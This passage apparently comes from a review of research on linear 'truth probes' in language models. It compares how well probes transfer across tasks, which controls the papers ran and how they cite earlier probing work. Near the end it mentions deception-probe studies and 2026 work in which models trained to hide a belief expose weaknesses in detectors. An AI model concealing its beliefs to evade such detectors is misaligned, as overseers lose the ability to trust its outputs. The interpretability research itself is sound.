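Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and trained new linear probes on what was left. A probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but one trained on cities no longer worked on other topics. They infer that the activations also contain features that track truth only within one topic. Their procedure is one round of iterative nullspace projection, which usually needs many rounds to erase a property, but they do not mention this precedent. They also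 did not do amnesic probing, since they leave interventions on the model to future work.

### Training on forty datasets

All the training statements in "Truth is Universal" are short factual claims. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a probe that would also work on summaries, trivia answers and sentence completions. They first showed that specialised probes transfer badly, by training probes on TruthfulQA, the questions about misconceptions that Li and colleagues had used, and testing them on eight other datasets.

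| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | Eight other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference in means | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model if the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |

Both probes did worse on new data than asking the model directly. Fine-tuning failed in much the same way, which suggests that the problem was more with the training data than with the linear probe.

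Liu and colleagues then trained probes on a collection of over 40 datasets. Accuracy on entirely new tasks rose to about 70%, 14 points more than with a probe trained on one dataset. They take this as support for a single shared boundary between truth and falsehood. The improvement is real, but 70% is far from what one would expect if the model had one clear truth direction and the probe had found it. Asking the model had already scored 63% on the same eight datasets, so the probe adds perhaps seven points to the model's own judgement. (The comparison is rough, since the example questions in that prompt came from TruthfulQA.)

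The probe needed only about ten examples per dataset, which is some evidence that it doesn't learn the task by brute force, for the same reason that learning from few examples gives a short description length in Voita and Titov's online code. The figure may understate the labelled data involved, because the method also uses a separate 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose which attention heads to read.

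### What the output already reveals

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), including Belinkov, compared transfer with a stricter baseline and came to the opposite conclusion. They let four models answer questions from ten datasets freely, marked each answer as right or wrong, and trained logistic regression probes on the activations to predict the mark.

Their first finding concerns which token to read. Earlier researchers had mostly read the last token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", Orgad and colleagues read the tokens of "Hartford" instead, which they locate with simple matching rules or by prompting a language model. These are the AUROC scores on Mistral-7b-instruct for trivia, for sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions (Winobias), and for arithmetic:

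| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model about the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

(A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities.)

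A probe works much better when it reads the right token. Orgad and colleagues say their probe always beats the other methods. This is true for these datasets but not for all the results in their appendix. On the base version of Mistral, the lowest token probability in the exact answer scored 0.85 on trivia, and the probe scored 0.84. On a test of inference between sentences, the average logit scored 0.93 and the probe scored 0.84.

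The third row is an odd measure of truth because the model has not yet answered at the end of the question. A probe that scores 0.82 there is predicting whether the model will make a mistake. This could be easy on Winobias, where models tend to go wrong when the pronoun contradicts a stereotype, as when "she" refers to a developer. A classifier could therefore predict many errors from the wording alone, and training one only on the text would show how much of the probe's score depends on the activations. Azaria and Mitchell had run a similar test with BERT, but Orgad and colleagues report no equivalent. Their baselines use the model's output probabilities and its assessments of its own answers.

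Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, which could suggest a universal truth direction, but most of the advantage disappeared when they subtracted the score of the best logit method on the same data. The probes still transferred between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. They conclude that truthfulness is "skill-specific" and that past evidence for generalisation may have been overstated.

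Two choices in the experiment favoured transfer, which makes its failure more convincing. The researchers selected the best layer and token for the dataset they were testing on, which someone using a probe on a new task could not do. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because the signal might be reversed. This meant no score could fall below 0.5, so scores above 0.5 meant little by themselves, as with the original scoring of CCS.

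The subtraction doesn't prove that there are many notions of truth, because a probe and a logit could both reflect one shared signal, which would give them equal scores and a difference of zero. The result does show that the transfer scores are not evidence of anything beyond what the output reveals. Belinkov's review recommends this kind of lower bound, and using it here reversed the apparent conclusion.

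The work of Orgad and colleagues also doesn't contradict "Truth is Universal" as directly as the titles suggest. Bürger and colleagues asked whether a sentence that someone else wrote is true, while Orgad and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer is right, which also depends on how hard the question is for the model. Orgad and colleagues also trained each probe on a single dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues found that variety in the training data was what helped. Orgad and colleagues suggest more diverse training data as a possible remedy.

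In a final experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This did better than picking the model's most frequent answer, by 30 to 40 points in some categories, and did best where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. They also report large gains in a category they define as questions the model never answers correctly, which is presumably a mistake. They take the gains as a sign that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. However, the probe was trained on up to 10,000 labelled answers, so some of its accuracy may come from regularities in what right answers look like. Here too, a text-only classifier would have helped to separate the effect of those regularities from what the model encodes.

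### Directions at right angles

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different tasks and found them nearly unrelated. Performance on a task still dropped substantially when the probe was trained on a mixture of all the other tasks.

Right angles alone would not show that the probes detect different things, as the discussion of Roger's 20 CCS directions had made clear. Azizian and colleagues ran a test that gets around this objection. They looked for the best probe for one task among all the weighted sums of the probes from six other tasks:

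$$\theta = c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2 + \dots + c_6\theta_6$$

If any of the six had been an orthogonal but equally good classifier for the new task, the search could have picked it, but the results were about as poor as with the mixture. This may be partly because the activations cluster by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is much less prominent.

### How a truth direction could arise

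Ravfogel and colleagues asked why a model would develop a truth direction. They attribute it to clustering in the training text, where true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. Their toy model assumes this clustering, and they checked the assumption on about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

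In the toy version, every training example contains two subjects and two attributes, like "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair was correct must hedge on the second. With a very large number of attributes, keeping track of truth saves it

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

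bits on the last prediction. That is one bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the main experiment 99% were true, and the model learned to keep track of truth anyway.

Within about 1,000 training batches, the model had memorised the facts, but a linear probe still couldn't separate true from false examples. After about 7,500 batches, the probe suddenly could, and at around the same time the model became less confident after a false pair.

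This is a good answer to Hewitt and Liang's worry that probes may learn the task by themselves. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the same network throughout the network's training, and it failed until the network changed. Zhang and Bowman had made a similar comparison with untrained networks in 2018. The artificial data also contain no stylistic clues to truth, so the probe cannot have relied on them.

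The way the direction forms is also relevant to an old dispute about probing. The network adds up contributions from the subject and the attribute, and when the attribute is correct they partly cancel. The squared length of the resulting vector is smaller for a true pair than for a false one:

$$\|\zeta_{\text{false}}\|^2 - \|\zeta_{\text{true}}\|^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

where the α's and β's are positive weights that the network learns. A linear probe can't use this difference, because both classes are centred on the same point. The next step in the network rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges whatever remains of the short ones. After this step, a linear probe separates the classes.

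Rescaling raises the probe's accuracy from chance to a high score, even though it cannot add information about truth, by the data-processing inequality. This is an unusually clear example of Pimentel and colleagues' distinction between the amount of information and the ease of extracting it, but Ravfogel and colleagues do not mention the connection.

Finally, they tested a real model, Llama 3 8B. It assigned the right answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This fits their hypothesis that the truth direction lowers the model's confidence, but a stricter test would be to remove the direction and see whether false sentences still lower the probability. Ravfogel had helped to invent the standard tool for removing directions.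 The researchers also don't describe a comparison with a random direction, the control that had made such a difference in "Amnesic Probing".

### Controls and whom they credit

The later papers include more controls than Burns and colleagues ran, but rarely credit the probing literature for them. The next table lists the main controls.

| Paper | Random labels | Baseline without a probe | Transfer test | Direction removed or added | Credit |
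|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | Random words and opinions planted in the prompt | None | None | Planted feature removed by normalising | Farquhar and colleagues, for the planted features |
| Bürger and colleagues | None | None | New topics, sentence types, languages and role-play | Truth directions removed, new probe trained | Levinstein and Herrmann and Marks and Tegmark, for negation; nobody for removal |
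| Liu and colleagues | Not examined | Model's own judgement, answer probability | New tasks and datasets | Not examined | Kadavath and colleagues (2022), for the model's judgement |
| Orgad and colleagues | None | Model's own judgement, logits, probabilities | Ten datasets | None | Kadavath and colleagues and others, for the output methods |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | None for the probe | None | None | Truth direction added | Li and colleagues and a 2024 paper on steering |

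None of the four groups other than Liu's trained its probes on random labels as a control. That omission is easy to defend, since there is no agreed version of the control task for whole sentences. Omitting a text-only classifier is harder to defend, because one is simple to train. Without it, one cannot tell whether a probe detects more than an attentive reader of the same text would.

Transfer tests became routine, and the citations show that the immediate reason was the published failures of earlier truth probes rather than Belinkov's earlier warning about datasets. Bürger et al. and Liu et al. both begin from those failures.

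### Citation grades

The table uses the same grades as before. It also lists three ungraded 2025 papers on deception probes: *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack and colleagues) and *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues).

| Paper | Date and version checked | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing | Comparable check run | Omission raised in a public review |
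|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | July 2024; version of October 2024 | Absent (Alain and Bengio named) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: planted features | Not examined |
| Bürger and colleagues | July 2024; version of October 2024 | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: transfer tests, probes after removal, check on the reason to lie | Not examined |
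| Liu and colleagues | July 2024; version of December 2024, opening sections | Used (Alain and Bengio named) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Yes: transfer tests, output baselines | Not examined |
| Orgad and colleagues | October 2024; version of May 2025 | Named (Alain and Bengio absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: transfer tests against an output baseline | Not examined |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 2025; not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
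| Parrack and colleagues | 2025; not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Azizian and colleagues | June 2025; references not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Yes: transfer tests | Not examined |
| Kretschmar and colleagues | 2025; not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
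| Ravfogel and colleagues | October 2025; version of the same month | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent (later erasure work cited for another purpose) | Yes: probes throughout training, data without stylistic clues | Not examined |

Liu and colleagues connect the two lines of work most directly. They cite Alain and Bengio, as well as Belinkov's review, when defining probing. They say that earlier work probed mainly for linguistic information, and cite two 2019 studies as examples. They also apply a method from Dalvi and colleagues (2019), which ranks the components of an activation by the weight a probe gives them. Applying this method qualifies the paper for the grade "used", although a stricter grader might reserve that grade for work that tests what a probe's score means.

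Orgad and colleagues, who include Belinkov, cite his review twice, both times for what a probing classifier is. They don't mention the shortcomings of probing, although the word "shortcomings" is in the review's full title, and they cite none of the papers on controls. A year earlier, Belinkov had regretted that "Representation Engineering", by Zou and colleagues, failed to engage with the earlier work on probing. The paper he co-wrote gives that work about as much space as "Representation Engineering" did, and omits amnesic probing, which Zou and colleagues had included. This could be defended on the grounds that citing a review stands in for citing everything it covers, but the same defence would apply to Li and colleagues and to Zou and colleagues, who also cite the review.

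Ravfogel and colleagues cite none of the four parts. They do cite a 2022 paper on erasing concepts that Ravfogel co-wrote, but for the finding that models encode many concepts linearly. They also thank Yanai Elazar, the first author of "Amnesic Probing", for comments on a draft, so ignorance of the literature cannot explain the omission. Laurito, an author of "Cluster-Norm", had also written a 2024 blog post on eliciting knowledge from models with Elazar, who knew the literature well, and several others.

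These cases weaken the idea that the citation gaps exist mainly because the two communities had no contact. Even people who developed the controls omitted them from their papers on truth. They may have considered the controls common knowledge by then, or irrelevant to a linear probe with a held-out test set. But two papers are too few to establish what is normal among NLP researchers.

### Truth and deception probes in 2026

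Papers from 2026 continue to test transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) picks answers to multiple-choice questions using a direction learned from right and wrong answers. It compares the directions learned from three datasets (school science, biology and TruthfulQA) in each of five models of up to eight billion parameters. The cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, never exceeded 0.31, and its absolute value was usually below 0.17. The largest cosine for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.10.

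The authors call these directions nearly independent, and for practical purposes they are. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of that model's activations, typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.10 may reflect a small shared component. Random directions are an imperfect baseline because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shuffling the labels and relearning the directions would give a better baseline, and would adapt the earlier use of random labels to whole sentences.

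*Correctness Is a Direction* tests how well the science direction transfers to other tasks by comparing it with the model's own log probabilities for the same test questions. Orgad and colleagues had used a similar baseline two years earlier.

Other researchers in 2026 have varied the reason a model says something false, which is not possible with simple statements about cities. Von Klinski and colleagues used characters with false beliefs, and Cooney used models trained to hide a belief. Both exposed weaknesses in existing detectors.
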